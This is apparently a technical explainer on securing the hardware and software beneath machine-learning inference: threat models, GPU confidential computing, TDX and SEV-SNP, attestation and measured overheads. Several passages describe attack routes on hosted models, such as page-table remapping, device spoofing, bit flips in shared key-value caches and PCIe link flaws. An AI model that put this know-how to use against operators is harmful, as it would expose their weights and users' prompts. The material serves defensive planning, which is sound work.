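# Securing the hardware and runtime stack beneath machine-learning workloads

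## Deciding what to protect, and from whom

A trained machine-learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that computes with them. That code usually runs on an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, most often a graphics processing unit (GPU). The GPU sits in a server with an ordinary processor, main memory, disks and a network connection. Several layers of software sit between the model and the chip, and the model's owner wrote almost none of them. Anyone who controls one of these layers can copy the model, read what people type into it or alter its answers, without touching its training or sending it a prompt. Hardware and runtime security means keeping attackers out of these layers or limiting what they gain there.

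Protection costs money and slows the workload, so the first step is to decide what is worth defending and against whom. Suppose a firm rents a cloud server to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take 140 GB. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, examines a server the firm might rent, with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs of 80 GB each. The model needs at least two of those GPUs, which leaves 20 GB free and makes every word of every answer depend on the link between them. It may need more, because operators tell the serving software to leave part of the memory free. At a limit of 80 percent, two GPUs offer only 128 GB, which is too little for the weights.

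The firm controls its own software. The provider controls the building, the machine and everything underneath the firm's operating system.

### The path of one request

A customer's prompt reaches the server over the network, normally through an encrypted connection. That encryption ends, at the latest, at the inference server, the software that loads a model, queues requests and returns outputs. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source inference server. A web front end accepts the request and splits the prompt into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. It passes them to an engine, where a scheduler picks the requests for the next round of computation, and one worker process per GPU runs that round. Until the GPU stage, the prompt is held in main memory, first as readable text and then as token numbers, which anyone with the model's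 vocabulary can turn back into text.

The worker calls PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks, which in turn calls CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs. CUDA relies on a driver that runs partly in the worker's process and partly in the kernel, the operating system's privileged core. This software copies data to the GPU and starts GPU kernels, the programs that run on it. According to Gu and colleagues, each time the software starts a GPU kernel, it fills in a small record that includes the memory address of the GPU kernel's code. The GPU reads this address and begins executing there. An attacker who overwrites the address first can make the GPU run different code without changing the model or the original program. This is *control-flow hijacking*, which means making a program execute instructions in an order, or from a place, that its author did not intend.

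Ordinary programs use virtual addresses, which a page table translates into locations in physical memory one page at a time. A page is usually 4 KB. The processor's memory management unit looks up each address and blocks any access that the table does not permit. Physical memory is divided into frames of the same size as pages. In the numbering that the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* uses, frame 2 starts at byte 8,192 and frame 3 at byte 12,288. *Memory remapping* means changing which physical location a program's address refers to while the program runs. Suppose that page 7 of the inference server's memory maps to frame 2, which holds part of the firm's standing instructions to the model. An attacker who can edit the page table could change that entry from 2 to 3. The server would still read page 7, but it would get whatever the attacker had put in frame 3.

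The firm's operating system runs in a virtual machine, called the guest, rather than directly on the hardware. The host is the physical machine with its controlling software, and the hypervisor is the part of that software that creates virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The addresses the guest treats as physical are therefore a second layer, which the hypervisor's tables translate into real locations in memory (the Linux kernel documentation's *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* lists this as "two dimensional paging"). An attacker could remap page 7 in either the guest's table or the hypervisor's, and the hypervisor can edit its own table without breaking into the guest.

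A guest also needs a disk and a network card. The host usually supplies paravirtualised devices, which exist only in software, and the guest runs drivers written to exchange data with the host through shared memory. The common standard on Linux is virtio. The guest allocates buffers and lists them in a ring, and the host reads from or writes to them. Every file and network packet that takes this route passes through memory the host can access.

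According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Virtio on Linux*, a device on the usual bus presents a vendor number and a device number, and the operating-system kernel picks a matching driver. For a virtual device, the hypervisor supplies both numbers. A host can therefore attach its own program under a disk's numbers, and the guest will load the disk driver and start reading model weights from that program. This is one form of *device spoofing*, which means making a false, altered or distant device pass for the genuine one expected.

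Shared buffers in software would be too slow for the GPU, so the host gives the guest direct use of the physical device, an arrangement known as passthrough. The GPU then reads and writes main memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying the data. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO*, on the Linux framework for passthrough, ranks DMA as the greatest risk that a device poses to the integrity of the whole system, since a device with unrestricted access could read or overwrite any other guest's memory.

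The remedy is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device may reach. It cannot always isolate devices from one another. Some bridges let the devices behind them exchange data without going through the IOMMU, and Linux puts such devices into one group that only a single owner may use. Linux also offers a mode with no IOMMU protection, enabled by a setting with "unsafe" in its name. A renter cannot inspect these settings from inside a guest and has to ask the provider. Because the host configures the IOMMU, it protects the host and the other guests from the firm's GPU but does not protect the firm from the host.

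Firmware, the software built into the hardware, sits beneath all of this. The server has boot firmware and usually a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the server remotely. The H100 has several processors of its own. One of them, the GPU System Processor, initialises the chip and manages its resources using code that NVIDIA signs but does not publish.

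The GPU then runs the model, whose weights are already in its memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a serving system loads the weights into GPU memory once, at start-up, and then reads them in every pass without modifying them. As the tokens go through the model's layers, the GPU stores intermediate results for each one in the key-value cache, so that it need not compute them again for the next token. Because the firm has split its model across GPUs, they also exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Each pass yields one new token per request. The worker returns the token to the engine, which converts it to text, and the front end sends the text out through the virtual network card.

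### What there is to protect

The firm can encrypt its disks and network traffic but not the computation, because code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them, as Gu and colleagues state. Every asset is therefore unencrypted somewhere. The last three rows of the table matter to the firm only if it also trains or fine-tunes the model.

| Asset | Where it lies unencrypted |
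|---|---|
| Weights | GPU memory, for as long as the service runs; main memory and the connection to the GPU during loading; disk, unless the firm encrypts it |
| Prompts | The guest's main memory, GPU memory, any logs |
| Outputs | GPU memory, then the guest's main memory, any logs |
| Key-value cache | GPU memory; an external cache service, if the firm uses one |
| Training data | Disk, unless encrypted; main memory; GPU memory, batch by batch |
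| Gradients (the corrections that a training step computes for each weight) | GPU memory; links between GPUs and between servers |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | Disk, unless encrypted; main memory during saving and loading |

The weights of a running service make a better target than those of a model in training. During training, the weights change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. A finished model sits unchanged in rented GPUs for weeks, so an attacker can steal it in parts over several days. Jain and colleagues describe how PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large contiguous regions, in the order the model uses them, which is regular enough for someone with only the raw bytes to work out where one layer ends and the next begins.

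People tend to forget the key-value cache. Gordic's account gives its size per token in each layer as two (a key and a value) times the number of key-value heads, times the size of a head, times the bytes per number. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and eight heads of size 128, at two bytes per number, needs about 0.33 MB per token. The firm's spare 20 GB would hold some 61,000 tokens of other people's conversations, about the length of a short novel. The entries can remain after a conversation ends, because vLLM by default keeps the finished blocks so that a later request with the same opening can reuse them, and discards their contents only when it needs the space.

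Security practitioners sort losses into three kinds, which look different in inference and in training. A loss of *confidentiality* means somebody has read something they should not have. In inference, a competitor might copy the firm's model and serve it without having paid to train it, or a stranger might read customers' prompts. In training, the main risk is that someone obtains the data, either directly or through gradients, which contain information about the examples used to compute them.

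A loss of *integrity* means that the weights, the inputs or the computation have changed without the owner's consent. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. An operator would soon notice a collapse like that. A change with a smaller effect is probably more dangerous, because the service still answers fluently but is wrong about one subject. In training, the damage also accumulates, because a false gradient alters the weights from which the next step starts, and every later checkpoint inherits the error.

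A loss of *availability* means that the model returns no answers, or that a training run stops and loses all work since its last checkpoint. Hardware protection does very little to prevent this, because whoever owns the machine can switch it off. Gu and colleagues leave denial of service by the host outside their threat model, as does *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao. The firm has to get availability by other means, such as a contract, a second provider and checkpoints stored elsewhere.

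### Five attackers

A *remote user* has an account, or only the address of the service, and can send whatever the public interface accepts. The user has no direct access to memory but can influence a good deal of code, because every request passes through the front end, the tokeniser and the scheduler. vLLM's processes also exchange control messages and prompts over internal connections, and if the firm's network exposes those connections, a remote user can attack much more than the public interface.

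*Another tenant* is another customer whose work runs on the same hardware. How much this attacker can reach depends on what the customers share. Tenants in separate guests share the host and the network, and perhaps the fabric that connects the GPUs, where Jain and colleagues see a potential for one tenant's GPU to access the memory of another's. Tenants of one inference server share far more. If their prompts begin with the same text, vLLM keeps a single physical copy of the cached blocks for all of them, without integrity protection. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who corrupts that copy through faults in the memory hardware, which silently makes other tenants' answers wrong. An optional setting, off by default, limits the sharing to one organisation or group of tenants.

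With a *compromised container*, the attacker is already inside the guest, perhaps through a poisoned software library or a flaw in the inference server. A container packages a program with its files and separates it from other programs, but all containers in a guest share one operating-system kernel. Linux developers have always planned for this kind of attack, which Reshetova and Bilbao summarise as an attacker in an ordinary program who reaches the kernel through system calls and device drivers. A container that uses a GPU needs access to the GPU driver, which is large and privileged. If the container runs the model, the attacker already has the weights and prompts and doesn't need to escape the container.

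The *malicious or compromised host* is the provider, a dishonest employee of the provider, or an outsider who has taken over the hypervisor. By default this attacker has access to nearly everything. Reshetova and Bilbao describe the host as traditionally having "unlimited access to guest data", and Gu and colleagues report that the host's administrators can read and change both the control registers and the memory of an ordinary H100 GPU. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for a commercial model-hosting service, acknowledges that without hardware protection the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. Even if the provider is honest, a hypervisor is a large program with many ways in, and treating it as hostile avoids relying on it to have no bugs. The firm's own customers face the same problem, because to them the firm and its provider together are a single operator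 controlling both the hardware and the software of the service. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that such an operator can read all the service's inference data.

*Someone with physical access* can open the server. The easiest targets are the exposed connections: the PCIe bus between processor and GPU, the sockets of the memory modules, and the links between GPUs. Researchers have already reconstructed models from bus traffic alone. Jain and colleagues also count direct hardware probing of the GPU's memory as a threat. Gu and colleagues follow NVIDIA in excluding it, because the memory sits in the same package as the chip, under dense wiring and protective layers, and trying to open the package may well destroy it. The exclusion seems reasonable for a rented server in a guarded building, but less so for a machine that an adversary could take away and work on at leisure.

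The table shows what each attacker can reach without a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data from the machine's operator.

| Attacker | Reaches by default | Needs a flaw or a misconfiguration to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote user | Their own prompts and outputs; the code that handles requests | Other users' data, the weights, internal control connections |
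| Another tenant | Shared hardware and network; on a common inference server, reuse of the same cached blocks | The contents of another tenant's memory; changes to the shared cache |
| Compromised container | Everything inside that container; system calls and the GPU driver | Other containers, the guest's operating-system kernel, the host |
| Malicious or compromised host | All guest memory, virtual disks and network devices, GPU registers and GPU memory, firmware updates | Only what the firm encrypts under keys that never enter the machine |
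| Someone with physical access | Disks, memory modules, the PCIe bus, links between GPUs | Memory inside the GPU package |

An attacker who starts in one row of the table can move to another. A remote user who exploits a flaw in the inference server can gain control of its container, and a tenant who breaks out of a guest virtual machine can gain control of the host. A defence against attacks from a lower row can therefore be worth paying for even when the firm trusts the people who start there.

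What a firm should protect depends largely on the model. If anyone can download the model, its weights don't need to be secret, but they still need protection from tampering, and customers' prompts are still sensitive. If the firm has fine-tuned the model on its own records, the weights are also worth stealing, and the firm needs to plan for an engineer with a probe on the bus. Any firm that offers a public service also needs to plan for attacks from remote users and compromised containers. Renting a whole machine removes other tenants from that machine, but not from the surrounding network.

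The host is hard to protect against because neither encrypted disks nor careful configuration of the guest will keep it out of a running model. The firm can trust the provider, backed by a contract, or pay for hardware that shuts the provider out. Jain and colleagues believe that most inference today runs without such hardware, which would mean that most operators rely on trust, whether or not they made a deliberate choice to.

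## Turning on confidential computing for a GPU

Preventing the provider from accessing a running model requires protection in both the processor and the GPU. The processor hides a guest's memory from the hypervisor, and the GPU blocks the host's access to its memory and exchanges encrypted data with the guest. NVIDIA calls the GPU protection Confidential Computing. It introduced the feature in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. The GPU protection does not work without the processor's, because the guest holds the prompts and weights before they reach the GPU and has full control over the GPU's settings.

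### How the processor shields a guest

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) turn a guest into a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields from the hypervisor. Each guest has its own temporary key, which an engine in the processor's memory controller uses to encrypt data written to the memory modules and decrypt data read back. The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, but it never holds the key.

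Encryption alone would not stop the host from pointing page 7 of the inference server at a different frame. TDX therefore gives control of the page tables for private memory to a module that Intel signs and the hypervisor cannot alter. SEV-SNP leaves the tables with the hypervisor but keeps a separate record of which guest owns each frame, and at which address, and the processor checks accesses against it. AMD's older SEV lacks this check. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, accept plain SEV but recommend SEV-SNP, and a renter should insist on it. (BadRAM and Battering RAM, two attacks that a later section covers, get around such checks by making two addresses lead to the same memory cells.)

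A confidential guest also has to exchange data with devices, which can access only the pages it marks as shared. This works well for a disk or a network card because the guest can encrypt a file or packet before putting it in a shared page, and the device only has to store or transmit the encrypted data. A GPU has to compute on the plaintext, so it needs a key to decrypt the data.

### From reset to the first GPU kernel

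A host administrator first switches the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then goes through secure boot, in which each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier piece has verified NVIDIA's signature on it. Gu and colleagues traced this chain on the H100 through three small processors inside the GPU.

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code fixed in the chip checks the FSP's firmware, as does the separate security controller on boards that have one. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the chip, starts next. Its firmware ships with NVIDIA's driver, so the driver in the guest places the files in unprotected memory and sends the FSP their location, hashes and signatures. The FSP copies the first part of the firmware and verifies it before letting it run. That part then copies the larger remainder into GPU memory, verifies it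 and starts it. If the host alters the files before they are copied, verification fails.

The third is the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed for confidential computing. It decrypts data from the guest, verifies signed commands and wipes memory. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 also switches on confidential mode and signs reports about the GPU's state, but according to a talk by NVIDIA engineers, the FSP does both. Gu and colleagues could not settle the question because the firmware is closed. Both processors lie inside the trusted boundary, so the answer makes no difference to a defender.

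The GPU sets aside most of its memory as the Compute Protected Region. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives 90 percent as an example. A firewall closes the window through which the host could normally read this memory. Once one of the GPU's compute engines has accessed the protected region, it cannot access memory outside that region, so a GPU kernel can't simply copy the weights to a place where the host can read them.

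The GPU protects the plaintext in this region with access control alone, whereas the CPU also encrypts main memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights are encrypted in GPU memory too, but they measured performance and assumed the security properties.

The guest's driver and the GSP then agree on keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a public value and combines the value it receives with its own secret. Both arrive at the same master secret, which someone who sees only the public values cannot work out.

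They derive 44 session keys from this secret, by Gu and colleagues' count. Thirty-two belong to the eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has two keys for ordinary programs and two for the operating-system kernel, one for each direction of transfer. The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each.

Before any CUDA program runs, the guest should check the GPU's attestation report, a signed list of hashes that shows which firmware the GPU has loaded. (The next section explains the check and how an attack called TEE.fail undermines it.) If the report passes this check, the guest marks the GPU as ready. SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the host again.

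### What happens to a prompt on the way

The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so data passes through a *staging buffer*, an area of shared memory that NVIDIA also calls a bounce buffer. For example, when the inference server sends a batch of token numbers, software in the guest encrypts them with AES-GCM, a cipher that also produces an authentication tag, and places the result in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it by DMA, checks the tag and decrypts the data into the protected region. Outputs return the same way, encrypted with a different key.

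The host can read the buffer, but it contains only ciphertext. If the host changes a bit, the tag no longer matches. Replaying an old message also fails. The guest and the GPU each keep a counter that is an input to the encryption of every message, so when the old ciphertext arrives again, the GPU's counter has advanced and the tag doesn't match.

### Six data paths under examination

Data in the staging buffers is protected only if NVIDIA's software encrypts it before putting it there. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined whether the software encrypts everything it should. Their server had two AMD EPYC 9634 processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s. Confidential mode on that host did not support several GPUs at once, so they passed a single H100 through to a guest with 64 GB of memory. They tested two guests, one running Red Hat Enterprise Linux with NVIDIA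 driver version 550 and the other Ubuntu with version 570.

Much of the system is closed, so the researchers observed it indirectly. They added logging to the parts of the driver that NVIDIA publishes. For the closed parts, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA calls, with a modified copy that recorded each call. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would, and used NVIDIA's patents to interpret what they saw.

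Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB window of control registers from the host, four bytes at a time. With protection off, 7.94 percent of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value, compared with only 1,042 reads with protection on. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 fields contain, and the researchers want it to. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones a host could write to.

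Gu and colleagues then followed six paths between the guest and the GPU. The first carries commands from the driver to the GSP. The software encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's metadata in plaintext, including sequence numbers and the pointers to the next item to read or write. A host can use this metadata to follow the driver's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. It could also change the pointers to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues describe this as a possible partial loss of integrity and do not report a working attack. They recommend encrypting the metadata too.

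The second path moves blocks of memory between the driver and the GSP. Researchers recorded 4,394 such transfers over one guest's lifetime. The contents were encrypted, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so a host that times the transfers can learn something about their size. Constant-time handling or added noise would hide the difference.

The third path carries reports of memory faults. Gu and colleagues triggered these faults with their own faulty program. The GSP encrypts the reports, and only a pointer that moves with each new fault remains visible. The researchers rate the risk as low because faults are rare.

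Unified Virtual Memory, which moves pages between main memory and the GPU automatically, uses the fourth path. It begins with a set-up channel to SEC2. This channel's queue and completion signals are in shared memory, neither encrypted nor signed. A host could redirect the queue to its own list of commands, but SEC2 checks the signature on every command and should reject any forgery. The channels used afterward keep their queues in protected memory, and the software encrypts the commands it sends them.

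The fifth path carries orders to wipe memory. The driver signs these orders but does not encrypt them, so a host can see when a wipe happens but cannot change the order. The host can tamper with the signal that reports a wipe as finished, because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it. Older drivers signed these orders with a key that also had other uses. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for wiping. One is still unused, and Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the orders with it later.

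The sixth path matters most to the firm because it carries CUDA's own traffic: weights, prompts, GPU kernel code, and the launch records that specify where that code begins. Gu and colleagues establish less about this path than about any other. They saw CUDA fetch the right kinds of keys, but the rest happens inside closed software, and they call their account of it speculation.

On a Blackwell GPU, Asad and Grunseid counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption routine, covering 8.44 GiB, while 8.25 GiB travelled from the GPU to the guest. Bulk data therefore appears to be encrypted in that direction. Nobody outside NVIDIA has shown the same for the launch records.

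None of the six paths exposed prompts or model weights to the host. The weaknesses are in the metadata. A host that exploits them would learn when and how hard the GPU is working, and might disturb the order of its work. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper quotes no reply.

### What NVIDIA leaves out of its threat model

Nertney and Mandakolathur list the attacks that the GPU's confidential mode should withstand: software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, replayed data, rollback to old firmware, and "basic" physical attacks such as a probe on the PCIe bus. They exclude denial of service and "sophisticated" physical attacks. They count memory-bus interposers (small circuits between a memory module and its socket) as basic attacks. Protection against interposers depends on the processor, and Battering RAM suggests they were too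 optimistic.

The hardware also does not protect against flaws inside the guest. NVIDIA states that its confidential containers do not cover vulnerabilities in the application, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected hardware. Nor does the hardware stop someone with legitimate access to the guest. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, which many operators use to manage containers, can open a command line with root privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. If the provider runs Kubernetes for the firm, the provider's staff could regain access this way. *ENCLAVEX* releases secrets only to a verified application, so an administrator who enters the guest does not find the keys.

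### Letting the GPU into the guest's private memory

With staging buffers, software has to encrypt each object separately, and any object that a programmer overlooks is sent unencrypted. A newer design removes the buffers by using the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), which lets a device join the guest's trust boundary and use the guest's private memory directly. Another standard, PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), has the hardware at each end encrypt everything on the link. The processor must also support the scheme, which Intel does with TDX Connect and AMD with SEV-TIO.

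According to Gu and colleagues, a trusted component on the processor's side opens an SPDM session with a counterpart inside the GPU. It checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the guest, which makes the final decision. If the guest accepts the GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU use DMA to access the guest's private memory. On Intel machines, Intel's signed module manages the address translation for these transfers, and trusted packets carry a marker bit. On AMD machines, the IOMMU keeps a table of each device's security status. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must be able to forward encrypted traffic.

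TDISP is faster than staging buffers and leaves fewer gaps for programmers to overlook, but it requires more trust in the GPU. A GPU with compromised firmware could read private memory that the guest never meant to share, whereas with staging buffers it can read only what the guest sends it.

Renters can't count on TDISP yet. Gu and colleagues report that, according to its release notes, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still supported only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow. Asad and Grunseid, using driver 595, found that TDISP was not yet shipping on their system. Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, was also still waiting for Linux support.

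The link encryption has already needed a correction. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025), published on 9 December, describes three flaws in the standard itself. Four Intel employees discovered them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

- CVE-2025-9612: an attacker on the link can reorder encrypted packets without detection, so that the receiver processes stale data.
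- CVE-2025-9613: after a request times out, its identifying tag can come back into use too early, and the receiver may then match an answer to the wrong request.
- CVE-2025-9614: when a device moves from one owner to another, leftover writes from the old session can take effect in the new one.

To exploit the flaws, an attacker needs physical or other low-level access to the link. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) rates each flaw's severity at 1.8 out of 10 and lists its EPYC 9005 processors as possibly affected. The CERT Coordination Center lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. New firmware fixes the flaws, and without it the operating system may not detect an attack. A GPU that still uses staging buffers does not depend on the link's encryption, so the flaws become relevant to the firm when its provider switches to TDISP.

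### Links between GPUs, and other makers' chips

The firm's model does not fit on one H100, so the GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink in every pass. For this, NVIDIA offers a mode on Hopper called Protected PCIe, which works only on eight-GPU servers and gives all eight GPUs to a single guest. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs goes through encrypted staging buffers, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance, citing an NVIDIA presentation. No other tenant shares the eight GPUs, so the main risk is from someone who can tap or control the NVLink connections or the switches between them. The mode requires driver version 570 or later, and NVIDIA supports it under the KVM and Hyper-V hypervisors.

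Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one guest. With encryption on, the NVLink switches cannot copy a message to several GPUs at once, so software that relies on this must send the data another way.

The Rubin generation extends the boundary to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA describes as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it from the second half of the year, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* (2026) later reported production at scale. NVIDIA promises that the rack will run almost as fast with encryption as without it. Egan (2025), in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, lists secure interconnects, key management and attestation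 for clusters among the problems that still need work, and observes that vendors and cloud providers have developed their protocols with little input from other security specialists. An independent examination of the Rubin rack, like the one Gu and colleagues made of the H100, would therefore be worthwhile before anyone puts a very valuable model on it.

AMD's accelerators are harder to assess. VentureBeat, comparing the Rubin rack with AMD's Helios, says NVIDIA builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD prioritizes open standards for connecting accelerators. An open standard for a link does not by itself block the host's access. SEV-SNP protects a guest on an AMD processor but does not extend to an AMD accelerator.

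Google makes its own accelerators, called TPUs, but the confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA announced with Google Cloud use Blackwell GPUs. A firm considering a TPU or an AMD accelerator should ask the provider whether the host can read the accelerator's memory, which links carry encrypted data, and whether the chip produces an attestation report the customer can check. If the provider can't answer, the firm should assume the host has access to its data.

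### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how confidential computing affects throughput on a server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They used SGLang, an open-source inference server comparable to vLLM, and ran each workload twice from the same disks, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. The table gives the total output tokens per second across all requests.

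| Model and set-up | Simultaneous requests | Protection off | Protection on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, SGLang as shipped | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one GPU, SGLang as shipped | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs, modified SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, modified SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens | 32 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
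| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, modified SGLang, answers of 256 tokens | 32 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |

Latency follows the same pattern. For the small Qwen model, the average wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the average time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. For Nemotron, the wait for the first token rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

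With confidential computing on, the GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as before. The protection adds time when data or commands cross a boundary, which happens whenever the processor submits work to the GPU. A submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. If a pass takes *T* microseconds without protection and needs *n* submissions, protection lengthens it by roughly 12*n* microseconds, or by a fraction 12*n*/*T*.

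Asad and Grunseid checked this against a 9-billion-parameter model running on vLLM with eight requests at once. Each pass needed about 185 submissions, which predicts a delay of about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per pass grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Each pass therefore took about 50 percent longer, and output fell by a third. With a larger batch or model, the GPU computes for longer in each pass while the number of submissions stays about the same, so the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of the total. They project that this share would shrink towards 15 percent at the batch sizes common in production.

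An operator can also reduce *n* with a *CUDA graph*, a recorded sequence of GPU kernels that the processor submits as one unit. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per pass, protection made the pass take 2.41 times as long when the processor submitted each launch separately and 1.04 times as long when one graph contained them all.

The 38.9 percent loss in the table comes instead from the GPU standing idle during copying. SGLang normally copies the last tokens back to the processor while the GPU works on the next ones, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for that copy to finish. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even in normal mode, so the wait added little delay. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker thread and made some smaller changes. A compressed 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 then ran within 0.6 percent of its normal speed with up to 32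 requests, although one combination of long prompts and long answers was still 6.5 percent slower.

Encrypted NVLink adds overhead to every byte, so larger batches do not remove it. Bandwidth fell by 10 to 18 percent, depending on the type of transfer. The effect on users depends on how long the GPUs spend exchanging data. When a model is split within each layer, the GPUs exchange results for every prompt token in every layer before the first word of the answer appears. After that, each pass handles only one new token per request. Longer answers spread the slow start over more output, which is why the loss for MiniMax was 14.4 percent at 256 output tokens and about 3 percent at 2,048.

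Other measured losses range from 1.0 to 62.8 percent. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300 GPUs with optimised software. Yin and Wang (2026), also using B300s, found that arithmetic ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed but that output fell by 13 to 27 percent when serving language models. On an H200, the last Hopper model, Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 62.8 percent with one request at a time and 35.0 percent with 64. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on short prompts and answers, which is close to the worst case.

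Most of these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, but the differences between them seem to come more from model size and software than from vendor bias. An overhead figure means little unless the source also gives the model, the number of simultaneous requests and the version of the inference server.

Confidential mode slows training more, because GPUs exchange data throughout. On eight B200s, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, which is 13 percent longer. Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so a training run across several servers has to send that traffic through the processors and the staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training.

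Some drawbacks don't appear in the benchmarks' headline numbers. Encrypted transfers from the processor to a B200 reached between 3.5 and 10 GB per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. Loading the firm's 140 GB of weights would therefore take at least 14 seconds and perhaps 40, instead of about three. Engineers also lose their usual tools for timing GPU kernels, because NVIDIA disables these tools to close off side channels.

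### Choices for the rented server

The firm can leave confidential mode off if its weights are public and its customers accept that the provider could read their prompts. Otherwise, because the weights need at least two GPUs, the firm would have to use Protected PCIe and rent all eight H100s in the server. That would keep the hypervisor and the provider's remote administrators from accessing the weights and prompts, but someone who can tap NVLink could still read the data crossing it. Compressing the weights to four bits per parameter would reduce them to 35 GB, so the model would fit on one H100 and wouldn't use NVLink. The firm would first have to test whether the compressed model still answers well enough.

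A single B200 is probably the better choice. It has 183 GB of usable memory, so the uncompressed weights fit with 43 GB left over, less any margin the serving software keeps free. Confidential mode takes a fixed 0.7 GB, and no traffic crosses NVLink. The nearest measurement, Asad and Grunseid's test with the 72-billion-parameter model, suggests a loss of around one percent, provided the inference server has the separate worker for copying. If one GPU is too slow, the firm can run a complete copy of the model on each of several B200s, which also avoids NVLink. It should split the model only if a longer context or a larger model requires it, and then over as few GPUs as possible.

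Before signing a contract, the firm should ask the provider which processor protection the server uses and whether the GPU connects through staging buffers or TDISP. If it uses TDISP, the firm should ask whether the firmware corrects the three link-encryption flaws. The firm should also ask who can open a command line inside the guest, because any provider staff who can do so can bypass the encryption the firm is paying for.

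## Checking that the device and its firmware are genuine

The firm cannot look inside a rented server, so without attestation it has only the provider's word about the hardware. With attestation, the processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software they have loaded. The firm checks both reports before it sends the machine any secrets, especially the key that decrypts the model's weights. If the firm uploads the weights encrypted and keeps the key elsewhere, the provider stores only ciphertext, and the model cannot run until the machine passes these checks.

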